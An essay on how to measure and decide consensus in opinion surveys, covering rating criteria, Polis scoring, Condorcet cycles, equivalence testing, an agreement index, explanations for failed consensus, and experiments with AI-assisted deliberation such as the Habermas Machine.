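Respondents were clearly wrong about the popularity of the status quo, at least among the people surveyed. It is less clear that they were wrong to feel outnumbered, because 40% is also a minority. Support was concentrated on the left and centre-left, while the centre-right was largely indifferent and the extreme right was opposed. This does not fit Lewandowsky's description of an "overwhelming level of endorsement" across the political spectrum. The winning option also has "fairer" in its name, which gives it a similar advantage to the one "Community Well-being" had in Australia.

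The gap between what people want and what they think others want is still worth measuring. Lewandowsky and colleagues expect people to do more for a change once they know that many others want it too. A cross-rating survey could measure the gap with one extra question that asks each group to guess the other's ratings. If group L guesses that group R would give the school compromise a 2, when R gives it 3.5, L's members may never propose it. Researchers could tell a random half of group L the true figure to test whether knowing it makes people more willing to accept the compromise.

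## Deciding whether there is consensus

In the cross-rating example, the school compromise scored 3.6 out of 5 in group L and 3.5 in group R. Whether that amounts to consensus depends on the consensus criterion, and two reasonable criteria can pick different winners from the same answers. Researchers have at least six to choose from:

| Criterion | An option does well if |
|---|---|
| Mean rating | its average score is high |
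| Majority | more than half of respondents accept it |
| Supermajority | a larger share accept it, such as two thirds or three quarters |
| Lowest group | even the least favourable group mostly accepts it |
| Condorcet winner | it beats each other option in a two-way vote |
| Group-informed consensus | the groups' acceptance rates, multiplied together, give a high number |

Karnofsky looked for a utopia with a mean rating of 4 out of 5. Suppose 70% of residents rate a school plan 5 and 30% rate it 1, while everyone rates a second plan 4. The means are 3.8 and 4, so by this measure the plans are about equally popular. But 30% of residents find the first plan completely unacceptable, and nobody objects to the second. If 80% rated the first plan 5 and 20% rated it 1, its mean would be 4.2, higher than that of the plan everybody accepts.

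A researcher who uses the mean lets some people's enthusiasm make up for other people's rejection. She also treats moving one person from 1 to 2 as equal to moving another from 4 to 5. This is hard to defend if a 1 means that the person couldn't bear to live under the arrangement.

Under a majority rule, each person counts equally however strongly they feel, so 51% who mildly like a plan can outvote 49% who detest it. The researcher also has to decide whether to count people who have no view. If 48% accept a plan, 30% reject it and 22% don't know, the plan has a majority of those with an opinion (62%) but not of all respondents.

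A supermajority rule better protects people who object to a change, but it also favours the existing arrangement. If 60% of a town want a new way of allocating school places and the rule requires two thirds, the old way stays, even though only 40% may want it. A researcher can avoid this bias by listing the existing arrangement as an option and holding it to the same threshold.

### Three options and three groups

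These criteria don't take account of who the objectors are. Broad support does, because an option must reach the threshold in every group. The table shows the share of each of three equally large groups that accepts three options:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Lowest group | Product of the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 20% | 66.7% | 20% | 0.162 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0.216 |
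| C | 75% | 70% | 40% | 61.7% | 40% | 0.210 |

Option A has the highest average and is the only one that two thirds of all respondents accept, but four in five members of group 3 reject it. Option B has the lowest average, but it ranks first when options are compared by their lowest group score or by the product of their group scores.

Judging an option by the group that rates it lowest gives every group a veto, however small. If group 3 were 2% of the population, its objections would still rule out option A. This may be right when the group would bear most of the burden, as a religious minority might under a new law on schools. It is harder to justify when the option would merely irritate the group.

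The product is a compromise between the average and the veto. Doubling acceptance in one group doubles the product, so going from 20% to 40% in a hostile group raises it as much as going from 40% to 80% in a lukewarm one. High enough acceptance in other groups can still outweigh one group's opposition. If acceptance of option C in group 3 rose from 40% to 42%, C would overtake B on the product, although most of group 3 would still reject C.

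Both criteria depend on how the researcher draws the groups. If she merges groups 2 and 3, acceptance in the merged group is 55% for A, 60% for B and 55% for C. The products become 0.495 for A, 0.360 for B and 0.413 for C, so A moves from last to first and B from first to last, even though nobody has changed an answer. B still has the highest acceptance in its least accepting group, but its lead over A shrinks from 40 points to 5.

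### How Polis forms groups and scores statements

The product comes from Polis, an online tool that draws up the groups itself. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, explain how the software turns these votes into groups:

1. It puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement, scoring agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0. Hardly anyone votes on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. It leaves out people who voted on fewer than seven statements.
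2. It uses principal components analysis to find the two directions in which participants differ most, and places everyone on a flat map. People who vote alike end up close together. The filled gaps pull people with few votes towards the middle, so the software moves them outwards again.
3. It uses k-means clustering, which sorts the points on the map into a given number of groups around central points. It tries two to five groups and keeps the number that gives the most compact and best separated ones.

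For each statement $c$ and group $g$, Polis then estimates the chance that a member of the group agrees, and multiplies these estimates over all the groups:

$$P(g,c) = \frac{1 + \text{agree votes}}{2 + \text{all votes}} \qquad \text{score}(c) = \prod_{g} P(g,c)$$

Adding the 1 and the 2 smooths the estimate, as if each group had two extra voters, one of whom agreed. If only three members of a group have voted and all agree, the estimate is 4/5, or 80%, instead of 100%. If 300 out of 300 agree, it is 99.7%. A statement therefore can't reach the top of the list on a few lucky votes. With 100 voters in each group, smoothing barely changes the products in the table above.

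Small and colleagues call the score "group-aware consensus", and *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis* (2023) calls it "group-informed consensus". Passes count toward the total number of votes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. A statement that 60% support and 40% feel unsure about gets the same score as one that 60% support and 40% oppose.

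In 2015, organisers in Taiwan used Polis to discuss whether and how Uber should be allowed to operate. Close to 2,000 people took part, including taxi drivers and Uber drivers, and 1,238 of them cast enough votes for the analysis. Polis sorted these voters into two groups, one for Uber and one against. The groups disagreed about whether Uber was regulated enough and whether its drivers were safer, but agreed that safety matters, that regulation should be fair and that drivers should need liability insurance.

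The agreement on insurance is the most useful of these because a government can write it into law and everybody knows roughly what it would mean. As with utopias, people agree more easily on vaguer statements.

Polis groups people by their answers, which goes against the usual advice but has a good reason behind it. The groups are split along people's main disagreements, so the test for consensus is hard to pass because a statement must win on both sides. But the score protects only the minorities that show up on the map. In the Uber discussion, the map captured about 28% of the variation in votes. A religious minority that votes like everybody else on most statements, and differs only on school holidays, would probably be counted as part of a larger group.

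Scores are also hard to compare between discussions with different numbers of groups. If 80% of every group agree, the score is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five. Taking the square root for two groups, or the fifth root for five, gets back to 80%. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) used Polis to collect principles for an AI system. Its effective cut-off was 0.723, equivalent to 85% agreement in each of its two groups. The researchers chose this cut-off to get a certain number of ideas, so it was not a standard for how much agreement is enough.

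### Condorcet winners and cycles

A Condorcet winner is an option that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote. Researchers can work out the results of these votes from people's rankings of the options, without holding the votes. They can also use ratings if they assume that a person who gives one option a 5 and another a 3 would vote for the first.

A Condorcet winner can be a compromise that few voters rank first. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, find that the Dutch party D66 would have beaten every other party head-to-head in 2010, when it got only 7% of the vote. But a Condorcet winner can also be an option that many people can't stand, like candidate A in Brams and Sanver's seven-voter example. A Borda count of the same ballots would elect C, the candidate everyone approves of, by 21 points to 19. Someone who insists on the Condorcet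 winner is deciding that the majority should prevail in every pair, even when its preference is slight and the minority's is strong.

There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose three residents rank three ways of allocating school places:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Council assigns | Parents choose | Lottery |
| Ben | Parents choose | Lottery | Council assigns |
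| Carla | Lottery | Council assigns | Parents choose |

Ann and Carla prefer council assignment to parental choice. Ann and Ben prefer parental choice to a lottery. Ben and Carla prefer a lottery to council assignment. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, which makes this a Condorcet cycle. If the town votes on two options first and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result. A chair who wants the lottery can get it by holding the first vote between the other two options.

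Such cycles do occur. In a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California, voters preferred Hutchinson to Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick to Manigo by 557, and Manigo to Hutchinson by 46. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, found another in a poll of Danes on their preferred prime minister. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, still considered it unsettled how much cycles matter in practice.

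The evidence suggests that cycles are very rare in national politics. Barbaro and Kurella used surveys on 253 elections in 59 countries, in which people had rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and found no cycle that prevented a winner in any of the 212 parliamentary elections. They found one in the 41 presidential elections, in Peru in 2011, but it disappeared when they weighted the answers to correct for under-represented voters. Only five of the 8,099 possible sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

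Which option wins can be much less certain than whether there is a winner. In the German survey from 2013, the Christian Democrats beat the Social Democrats by 799 respondents to 772. When Barbaro and Kurella repeatedly drew new random samples from the same answers, one of these two parties always beat all the others, but about a quarter of the time it was the Social Democrats.

Ballots from real elections give similar results. In *BallotRank*, Todd and Volić (2026) found a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections, 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish council elections and all 328 Australian elections they examined. However, only 74% of 22,309 polls from a free website had one. Many of these polls had few voters, so some will lack a winner because of ties. Figures that Electowiki's *Condorcet winner criterion* attributes to the site's operator support this explanation. There was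 a Condorcet winner in 83% of the site's non-political polls with at least 10 votes, compared with 98.8% of those with at least 300.

Barbaro and Kurella think that ideology prevents most cycles. When voters see three parties as left, centre and right, few of them put the centre party last, whereas a cycle requires many voters to put each option last. People may not see ways of running a society as points on a single scale like this. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found a Condorcet winner in 86% of its data overall but in only 37% of its city rankings. Its "elections" include Formula 1 seasons and the Tour de France, so these figures are weak evidence about public opinion, but they show that the frequency of cycles depends on what is being ranked. A survey of several unfamiliar utopias could produce more cycles than an election does, and checking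 for them takes a few lines of code.

### A gap that isn't significant

A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two groups agree, though researchers sometimes treat it as if it did. Suppose 35 of 50 parents accept a school plan, and 28 of 50 other residents do. The gap is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 33 points. The interval includes zero, so the gap isn't significant, but it also includes a gap of 30 points, which would be a serious disagreement. The survey was too small to tell whether the groups agree. If a non-significant difference counted as agreement, researchers would be more likely to find consensus when they interviewed fewer people.

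In an equivalence test, the researcher has to show that the gap is small. Before collecting data, she sets a margin, the largest gap she would still regard as unimportant. Then she runs two tests, one to rule out a gap larger than the margin in one direction and one to rule it out in the other. If each test uses the usual 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin:

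| Acceptance in the two groups | People per group | Gap | 95% interval | Significant? | 90% interval | Equivalent, with a margin of 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 56% | 50 | 14 | −5 to 33 | No | −2 to 30 | No |
| 66% and 61% | 1,000 | 5 | 1 to 9 | Yes | 1 to 9 | Yes |

(The intervals in the second row look the same only because of rounding.) The large survey shows that a difference exists and that it is small, while the small survey shows neither.

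Choosing the margin is another value judgement. Groups that plainly disagree can count as equivalent if the margin is 30 points, while almost no survey is large enough to show equivalence within 2 points. If about 60% of both groups accept a plan, a researcher needs roughly 410 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 10 points, and about 1,640 per group for 5 points. A sensible margin is a difference too small to affect the decision, and people from the groups concerned can help to choose it.

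Equivalent groups may both reject the plan, so to claim broad support, the researcher also has to show that acceptance is above the threshold in each group. Suppose the threshold is 60% and 66 of 100 people in one group accept. Allowing for sampling error with a one-sided 5% test, the true figure could be as low as 58%, so the survey hasn't established that the group passes. A sample of about 170 people with the same acceptance rate would be large enough to establish it.

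A plan is more likely to fail a test for consensus when the test compares many groups with small samples, even if support is the same in every group. If a plan has exactly 70% support in each of ten groups, and the survey reaches 100 people in each, the lowest result will typically be about 63%. A researcher who requires a measured 65% in every group would reject this plan more often than not. Larger samples or fewer groups would make this mistake less likely.

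### An index of agreement

Unlike these criteria, the index A, proposed in *Measuring Agreement in Ordered Rating Scales* (Cees van der Eijk, 2001), describes how closely people's ratings cluster. It is 1 if everyone gives the same answer, 0 if the answers are spread evenly over the scale, and −1 if half the people choose each end.

To calculate A, a researcher divides the distribution of answers into layers. For the first layer, the researcher finds the point on the scale with the fewest answers, ignoring points nobody chose, and takes that many answers from every point that has any. The researcher repeats this with the remaining answers until none are left. Each layer gets an agreement score, and A is the average of these scores, weighted by the number of answers in each layer.

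A layer on a single point scores 1, and a layer that covers the whole scale scores 0. For the rest, Ecker gives the formula

$$A_{\text{layer}} = U\left(1 - \frac{S-1}{K-1}\right) \qquad U = \frac{(K-2)\,T_U - (K-1)\,T_D}{(K-2)(T_U + T_D)}$$

Here $K$ is the number of points on the scale and $S$ is the number of those points that the layer uses. $U$ measures whether the used points are next to each other. To find it, the researcher looks at every set of three scale points of which the layer uses exactly two. $T_D$ counts the sets in which the unused point lies between the two used ones, and $T_U$ counts the others.

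Take the school plan that 70% of residents rate 5 and 30% rate 1. The bottom layer contains 30% of residents at each end, or 60% in total. Its three sets are points 1, 2 and 5, points 1, 3 and 5, and points 1, 4 and 5. All have the unused point in the middle, so $T_D$ is 3 and $T_U$ is 0. This makes $U$ equal to −4/3 and the layer's score −1. The remaining 40% all chose 5, so they score 1. Altogether,

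$$A = 0.6 \times (-1) + 0.4 \times 1 = -0.2$$

The plan that everyone rates 4 has an A of 1. The two plans have almost the same mean, 3.8 and 4, but very different values of A. For the 1,001 answers on a seven-point scale, few of which were near the mean of 5.12, A is about 0.26.

A high A can also mean that everyone hates the plan. If all residents rate it 1, A is 1. *An Introduction to the R Package Agrmt* (Ruedin 2023), a guide to software that calculates the index, therefore advises reporting a typical value such as the median next to it. A also falls when ratings differ in ways that don't matter for acceptability. If half the residents rate a plan 4 and half rate it 5, A is 0.75, although everyone accepts the plan. A is higher, at 0.8, if 95% rate it 5 and 5% rate it 1. The index is useful for spotting polarised answers behind a respectable mean, but it can't replace the results for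 each group.

### Fixing the rule in advance

To avoid hunting for agreement afterwards, the researcher writes all these choices down first. For the school survey, the plan might be:

1. Name the groups. They are parents of school-age children, other residents, and residents of the two poorest districts, whose children travel furthest. Some people belong to two groups and count in both.
2. Define acceptance. A rating of 4 or 5 counts as accepting a plan, and "don't know" counts as not accepting it.
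3. Set the threshold. A plan has broad support if acceptance is above 60% in every group, after allowing for sampling error.
4. Set the margin. The survey will describe parents and non-parents as agreeing only if an equivalence test shows that their acceptance rates are within 10 points of each other.
5. Work out the sample size. The margin requires at least 410 people in each of the two groups it compares. To have an 80% chance of passing a plan that 70% of the poorest districts accept, the survey needs about 140 people there.
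6. Decide what to do if several plans pass, or none. If several do, the one with the highest acceptance in its lowest group wins. If none does, the researcher reports that and doesn't lower the threshold.
7. Publish the plan, with a date, before the first resident answers.

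## What it means when no option has broad support

If every option in the school survey misses the 60% threshold in at least one group, the researcher follows her plan and reports that no option has broad support. The town will want to know why, because the remedy depends on the reason. Rewriting the descriptions could help if they confused residents, but it won't help if residents understood the plans and want opposite things.

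At least six explanations fit such a result, and several can be true at once:

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test |
|---|---|---|
| People's values conflict | Groups still disagree when they make the same assumptions about the facts | Tell respondents to assume the same outcomes for every option |
| The descriptions were poor | Even a society people like gets low ratings when the researcher describes it in the same style | Describe one and see |
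| The acceptable option was not on the list | People who reject different options ask for similar changes | Write the option they ask for and show it to new respondents |
| People distrust large change | An arrangement gains support when respondents think it already exists | Randomise which arrangement is the existing one |
| Answers were unstable or made up on the spot | Many people answer differently a few weeks later | Ask the same people again |
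| People lacked information or discussion | Acceptance rises after people learn about the options and talk, and stays higher | Randomly assign some respondents to do so |

### Conflicting values, poor descriptions and missing options

In Karnofsky's example of conflicting values, some people think it is important to get rid of economic inequality, while others think it is important to preserve it. If both sides care about inequality for its own sake, no rewording will produce a society that suits both. But people may disagree about an arrangement only because they expect different consequences from it. To test for this, a survey could ask respondents to assume that poor children do equally well under every school plan. If rival groups' ratings of the plans then converge, the dispute was mostly about facts.

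Karnofsky thinks utopias are hard to describe attractively, and he cites *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a rich and peaceful society whose citizens insist they are happy. Readers find this society horrifying, and Karnofsky suspects that almost any future would sound like this if described in enough detail.

A researcher could test whether the style of the descriptions lowers ratings by describing a real country as if it were a utopia. "The state gives every baby a number, and most toddlers spend the day in public nurseries" is a fair description of Denmark. If Danes who are happy with their country give this description a 2.5, the style is lowering the rating, and it probably lowered the utopias' ratings too. If they give it a 4.5, the style does not explain the utopias' low ratings.

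A researcher can look for a missing option by asking people who reject a plan what change would make it acceptable. If most opponents of parental choice mention travel, she can add free buses and test the revised plan with other residents. If half of them want the council to have more control and half want it to have less, their answers suggest a conflict of values. This method can show that an acceptable option exists, but it can't rule one out, because nobody can test every possible plan.

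### Distrust of large change

People may also reject an arrangement because it is too far from what they know. Karnofsky thinks this is often reasonable, because societies have mostly improved through small steps, and people could drop the ones that went badly. He gives the example of sex, which many people now treat about as casually as the characters in Huxley's *Brave New World* do, although that casualness was meant to alarm readers in the 1930s. But people who want to be monogamous generally face no pressure to stop, and Karnofsky thinks the changes have been more good than bad. Someone who lived through them one at a time might feel fine about a result she would have rejected in a survey.

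To measure distrust of change, a researcher can describe an imaginary town to two random halves of a sample. One half reads that parents in the town have always chosen schools and that the council now wants to assign places. The other half reads the reverse. If 65% accept parental choice when it is the existing system and 45% accept it when it is the new one, being the existing system adds 20 percentage points to its support. If 45% accept it in both versions, people dislike parental choice itself.

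Those 20 points needn't reflect irrationality. Changing systems costs money, and residents may reasonably assume that a system that has lasted for years works tolerably well. In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" for status quo bias. If people object to both a longer and a shorter school day, they should be able to explain why the present length is about right. Parents may well be able to, for instance because it fits their working hours. If nobody can explain it, status quo bias becomes more likely.

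Another test is to offer a random half of respondents a five-year trial with a guaranteed return to the old system. If acceptance is much higher in that half, many people were probably afraid of getting stuck. But a trial also exposes people to a bad plan for less time, so it should gain some support even from those who have nothing against change.

### How agreement disappears in packages

As the earlier example of a ten-feature society showed, a few objections to each feature add up when people must accept or reject everything together. If 93% of people accept each feature instead of 95%, the share who accept all ten falls from about 60% to

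$$0.93^{10} \approx 0.48$$

This assumes that objections to different features are unrelated. If the same 7% dislike all ten features, 93% accept the package. If a different 7% dislike each feature, 70% dislike something and only 30% accept the package.

The calculation also assumes that one objection is enough to make a person reject the package. If people will put up with one feature they dislike, the share who accept it rises to

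$$0.93^{10} + 10 \times 0.07 \times 0.93^{9} \approx 0.85$$

Whether this package gets 48% or 85% support therefore depends on how much people will tolerate, which ratings of single features can't show. The researcher should ask the same people to judge both the features and the package. If those who reject the package are mostly those who disliked a feature, it failed because objections to different features added up. If people like the features but still reject the package, much as Karnofsky did with *Walden Two*, the problem is the combination or the description.

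A majority can reject a package even if a majority supports every part of it. This is the Ostrogorski paradox, which the political scientists Douglas Rae and Hans Daudt described in 1976 and named after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early critic of political parties. Suppose five residents consider three school reforms, care equally about each, and vote for the package if they support most of it:

| Resident | Free buses | Later start | Uniforms | Vote on the package |
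|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | No | No | Against |
| Ben | No | Yes | No | Against |
| Carla | No | No | Yes | Against |
| Dev | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| Ella | Yes | Yes | Yes | For |
| **Result** | **3–2 for** | **3–2 for** | **3–2 for** | **3–2 against** |

The three reforms would lose as a package but pass if the town voted on each separately. Ann, Ben and Carla would then each dislike two of the three changes.

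The paradox requires fairly divided opinions. For the package to lose, more than half of the residents must each support less than half of the reforms. Even if everyone else supports all of them, average support for the reforms must be below

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 50\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 100\% = 75\%$$

The popular features in Karnofsky's survey, such as an end to hunger, all had at least that much support, so a society with only those features couldn't lose a majority vote in this way. It could still fall short of broad support if some people rejected it over a single feature. His utopias also had many other features for people to dislike.

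### Answers made up on the spot

The political scientist Philip Converse used the term "non-attitudes" for answers from people with no settled opinion. He drew on a study that interviewed the same Americans in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side in two successive interviews. If they had all answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have.

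On one question, about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, the answers fitted a very simple model. Some people have a fixed opinion, and everyone else answers at random. If a share $s$ have a fixed opinion, the share who take the same side twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

If 65% take the same side twice, as on a typical question, $s$ is only 30%.

With a third interview, researchers can tell random answers from genuine changes of mind. If people are changing their minds, the changes add up, so answers from the first and third interviews should match less often than answers from the first and second. If people are answering at random, both pairs should match equally often. For the question on power and housing, Converse found the pattern that random answers would produce.

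Christopher Achen argued in 1975 that Converse had blamed respondents for unstable answers that were caused by flawed questions. A vague question can get different answers from someone whose opinion hasn't changed. To check this, researchers can ask several questions about the same arrangement and average the answers. If people have real opinions, the errors partly cancel and the averages are much more stable over time than the single answers, but averaging won't help if people have no opinions.

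Random answers average 3 on a five-point scale, so they pull every result towards the middle and make consensus harder to find. If 30% of respondents answer at random, an option needs an average of 4.43 from everyone else to reach 4 overall. Random answers can't explain everything in Karnofsky's survey, though, because a feature can't average 4.5 if more than a quarter of respondents answer at random, even if all the others give it a 5. But people may guess more when they rate whole societies, which are harder to judge than "no one goes hungry".

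Random answers also can't explain sharp differences between groups. In the cross-rating example, group L rated parental choice 1.8 on average and group R rated it 4.5. If everyone had answered at random, both groups would have averaged about 3.

### Choosing a principle without knowing one's place

People might reject an option they would accept after learning more and talking to others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. In the 1980s the political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer turned this idea into an experiment.

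Groups of five students studied four principles for distributing income:

1. Make the average income as high as possible.
2. Make the lowest income as high as possible. This is the closest to Rawls's own view.
3. Make the average as high as possible, but let nobody fall below a floor.
4. Make the average as high as possible, but limit the gap between the highest and lowest incomes.

The students discussed the principles and tried to agree unanimously on one by secret ballot. They then drew an income class at random, and the experimenters paid them according to the principle they had chosen. If a group couldn't agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random. Of 81 groups, about 78% chose the floor, 12% the highest average and 9% the limited gap. Only one group chose to make the lowest income as high as possible.

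This is impressive agreement on a question that divides political parties, but the winning principle is also the most flexible. With a floor of zero it is the same as the first principle, and with the highest possible floor it is very close to the second. Groups that chose it also had to agree on how high the floor should be, which is what much of the argument in politics is about.

The veil also removed conflicts of interest. Discussion alone wouldn't do that outside the laboratory, where people already know roughly how much they earn. The result can't show how much the talking contributed, because every group both talked and chose behind the veil, and no students chose alone for comparison.

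In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026), Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues repeated the experiment with groups of AI agents in place of students. The agents also favoured the floor, more uniformly than people did, but their judgements varied with the language model and the language of their character descriptions. The result is weak evidence about human agreement, because the models may have learned about Rawls, or even about the original experiment, from their training data. Deck and colleagues also warn against treating such agents as stand-ins for people.

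### The Habermas Machine

A larger and more recent experiment used AI to help people find common ground. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind that they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works like this:

1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
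2. A language model drafts many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the most successful drafts.
4. The members rank these drafts and write criticisms of the winner, again in private.
5. The system writes new drafts that take the criticisms into account, and the members vote again.

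The researchers first compared the system with human mediators. In each of 75 groups, one member received some training and wrote a rival statement, with a generous bonus for winning. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals. Their statements were also somewhat shorter, but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

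People might endorse a group statement because it is better than any option they had seen, or because the process changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues could partly separate these effects because participants also rated the original question before and after the process. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the percentage-point gap between the two sides, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise of about 8 points is equivalent to one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In the first of three large samples, the share of groups whose members all took the same side grew from 22.8% to 38.6%.

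Most people didn't report changing their minds, however. After about 60% of discussions, participants said their view had stayed the same, and after two thirds they said the final group statement expressed their view better than their own original text. In at least a quarter of cases, then, people must have kept their view and still preferred the group's wording. Some of the machine's success therefore seems to come from writing a better option. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the simulated election in step 3 raised endorsement the most. This fits the idea that the system succeeds largely by searching through many drafts.

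The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people representative of the British population. On five of nine questions, opinion shifted in the same direction across groups. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Opinion on Brexit didn't move. Groups can become more united internally while the population stays divided, since 51% is far from consensus.

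People can also endorse a statement without accepting an arrangement. Tessler and colleagues point out that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. Residents on both sides could approve of "Most of us want parents to choose, but some worry about poorer families", but the town would still have to decide how to allocate places.

Vague statements might seem the easiest way to win such approval. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested this idea. They call a policy ambiguous if people disagree about what it permits in specific cases. For each case, they take the average judgement $\bar{x}$, where 1 means that everyone thinks the policy permits it and 0 that nobody does, and calculate

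$$4\,\bar{x}\,(1-\bar{x})$$

This is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly split. A policy's ambiguity is the average over all its cases.

Dong and colleagues applied the measure to one Polis discussion from Taiwan and three from Austria. More ambiguous statements didn't get more support from the less favourable group. Among the Habermas Machine's statements, the more ambiguous ones got fewer "strongly agree" answers and more lukewarm answers, while the share who disagreed hardly changed. So ambiguity seems to have made supporters less enthusiastic without reducing opposition.

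That counts against the view that leaving out details makes agreement easy to reach, but the evidence is only moderately strong. The study is correlational and used language models in place of human judges. Simulated and human scores for 20 university speech policies had a rank correlation of 0.48. The statements were all short, so the result may not extend to descriptions of whole societies.

Critics have objected to both the aim and the methods of the Habermas Machine. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that it overvalues agreement and reduces people to writing and rating opinions in isolation. He also notes that its designers removed questions likely to provoke extreme or offensive comments, so the experiments may have missed some of the conflicts that are hardest to resolve. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Alessandro Volpe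 objects that Habermas did not think discussion should be steered towards consensus. Habermas told a German newspaper in 2025 that the researchers had misunderstood his theory, as the blog post *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports. These objections are a reason not to treat more agreement as proof of a better discussion, though they don't show that the measured agreement was false.

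### Reasons or social pressure

People who agree after a discussion may have heard a good argument, or they may not want to be the odd one out. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer aloud. People went along with the actors about a third of the time, but much less often when they could write their answers in private.

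The Habermas Machine's participants wrote and voted in private, which should have reduced this pressure. In another 75 groups, participants only read and rated one another's opinions, and this wasn't enough to increase their agreement. But these participants didn't talk to each other either, so the comparison can't show what an ordinary conversation would have done.

The initial majority grew in 29 to 32% of discussions, and the initial minority grew in 20 to 26%. The majority may have grown more often because it had better arguments, or because people liked being on the winning side. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between how far a group's statements leaned towards the majority and how far its members moved that way. This is some evidence against simple conformity, though they could have missed a weak link.

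Participants may also have given the statements more weight because they knew an algorithm had written them. The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg suggest that people may have trusted the algorithm because it seemed objective, according to MINT's *Letter in Science (2025): 'AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes'* (2025). Researchers could test this by telling a random half of the groups that a person had written the same statements.

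To test whether residents accept a plan because of reasons or social pressure, a researcher could randomly assign them to four groups. One sees how many others accept the plan, one sees their arguments without the numbers, one sees both, and one sees neither. If the numbers alone sway people as much as the numbers and arguments together, the arguments add little. However, a resident who follows the numbers may be sensibly concluding that neighbours who know more about schools have good reasons, rather than conforming. Asking everyone again in private a month later would help, since agreement from pressure should fade faster than agreement from reasons.

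AI help had less encouraging results in an experiment with live discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to discuss for five minutes how to divide money among charities. In the larger of two studies, each of 225 groups had one discussion without AI, one with an AI that summarised what people had said, and one with an AI meant to fix problems such as premature agreement. Neither AI significantly increased consensus, but participants preferred having one. They often said it made the discussion more inclusive, although they didn't contribute more equally.

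The AI also changed some decisions. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one version of the AI than without it. Transcripts suggest that the AI sometimes gave an unusual proposal more weight by repeating it. The researchers didn't plan this analysis in advance and looked at nine charities, so the exact figure is somewhat uncertain.

This study was not a replication of the Habermas Machine, which drafts statements for people who never meet. The median group also scored 91 out of 100 for consensus after the first discussion, which left little room for improvement. Parisi and colleagues had told participants that groups that agreed more would have more influence over the real donations, so people may have agreed for reasons unrelated to the merits of the charities.

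### Different arrangements for different people

If the tests point to a real conflict of values, people could live under different arrangements. A survey may support this approach even if no single option has broad support. Suppose 50% of residents accept council assignment, 48% accept parental choice, and 4% accept both. Neither plan has broad support, but 94% of residents accept at least one. Researchers can calculate this figure from answers they already have and should report it alongside the results for each option.

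Robert Nozick gave the best-known defence of this idea in 1974. He argued that people differ too much for one kind of community to be best for everyone, and that nobody can work out in advance which communities will succeed. He concluded that people should try many kinds, and that those nobody liked would lose their members. The framework that protects this freedom is libertarian, but members of a community could share all their property or live under strict religious rules, provided that they had joined voluntarily and could leave.

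Karnofsky imagines a waiting room with doors to different worlds. A person who has picked a door might remember the waiting room and return whenever she likes by silently reciting a code, or she might forget it and find herself back there after ten years. Anyone can design a new world and add a door to it. Karnofsky says such a system could perhaps work for everyone.

Both proposals require people to agree on rules for living apart instead of on how to live, and some of those rules are contentious. The first is the right to leave, which does little for someone who has no money, doesn't know about other communities, or would never see her family again if she left. Leaving can also hurt those who stay. If 100 households share a fixed water bill of $1 million, each pays $10,000, but if 20 households leave, the others each pay $12,500. The community may want to charge people for leaving, and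 a high enough charge would stop them from leaving at all. The waiting room removes most of these problems, but a person who has chosen to forget the exit can't use it. People would have to agree on whether anyone may give up the right to leave for ten years, or for life.

Children don't choose the community they are born into. A religious community may think teaching children about other ways of life undermines its own, while its critics may think children who never hear of the alternatives aren't free to leave. Nozick recognised the problem and thought children must somehow learn about the alternatives. Someone must therefore be able to overrule parents, and the communities have to agree on who that is and how much children must learn.

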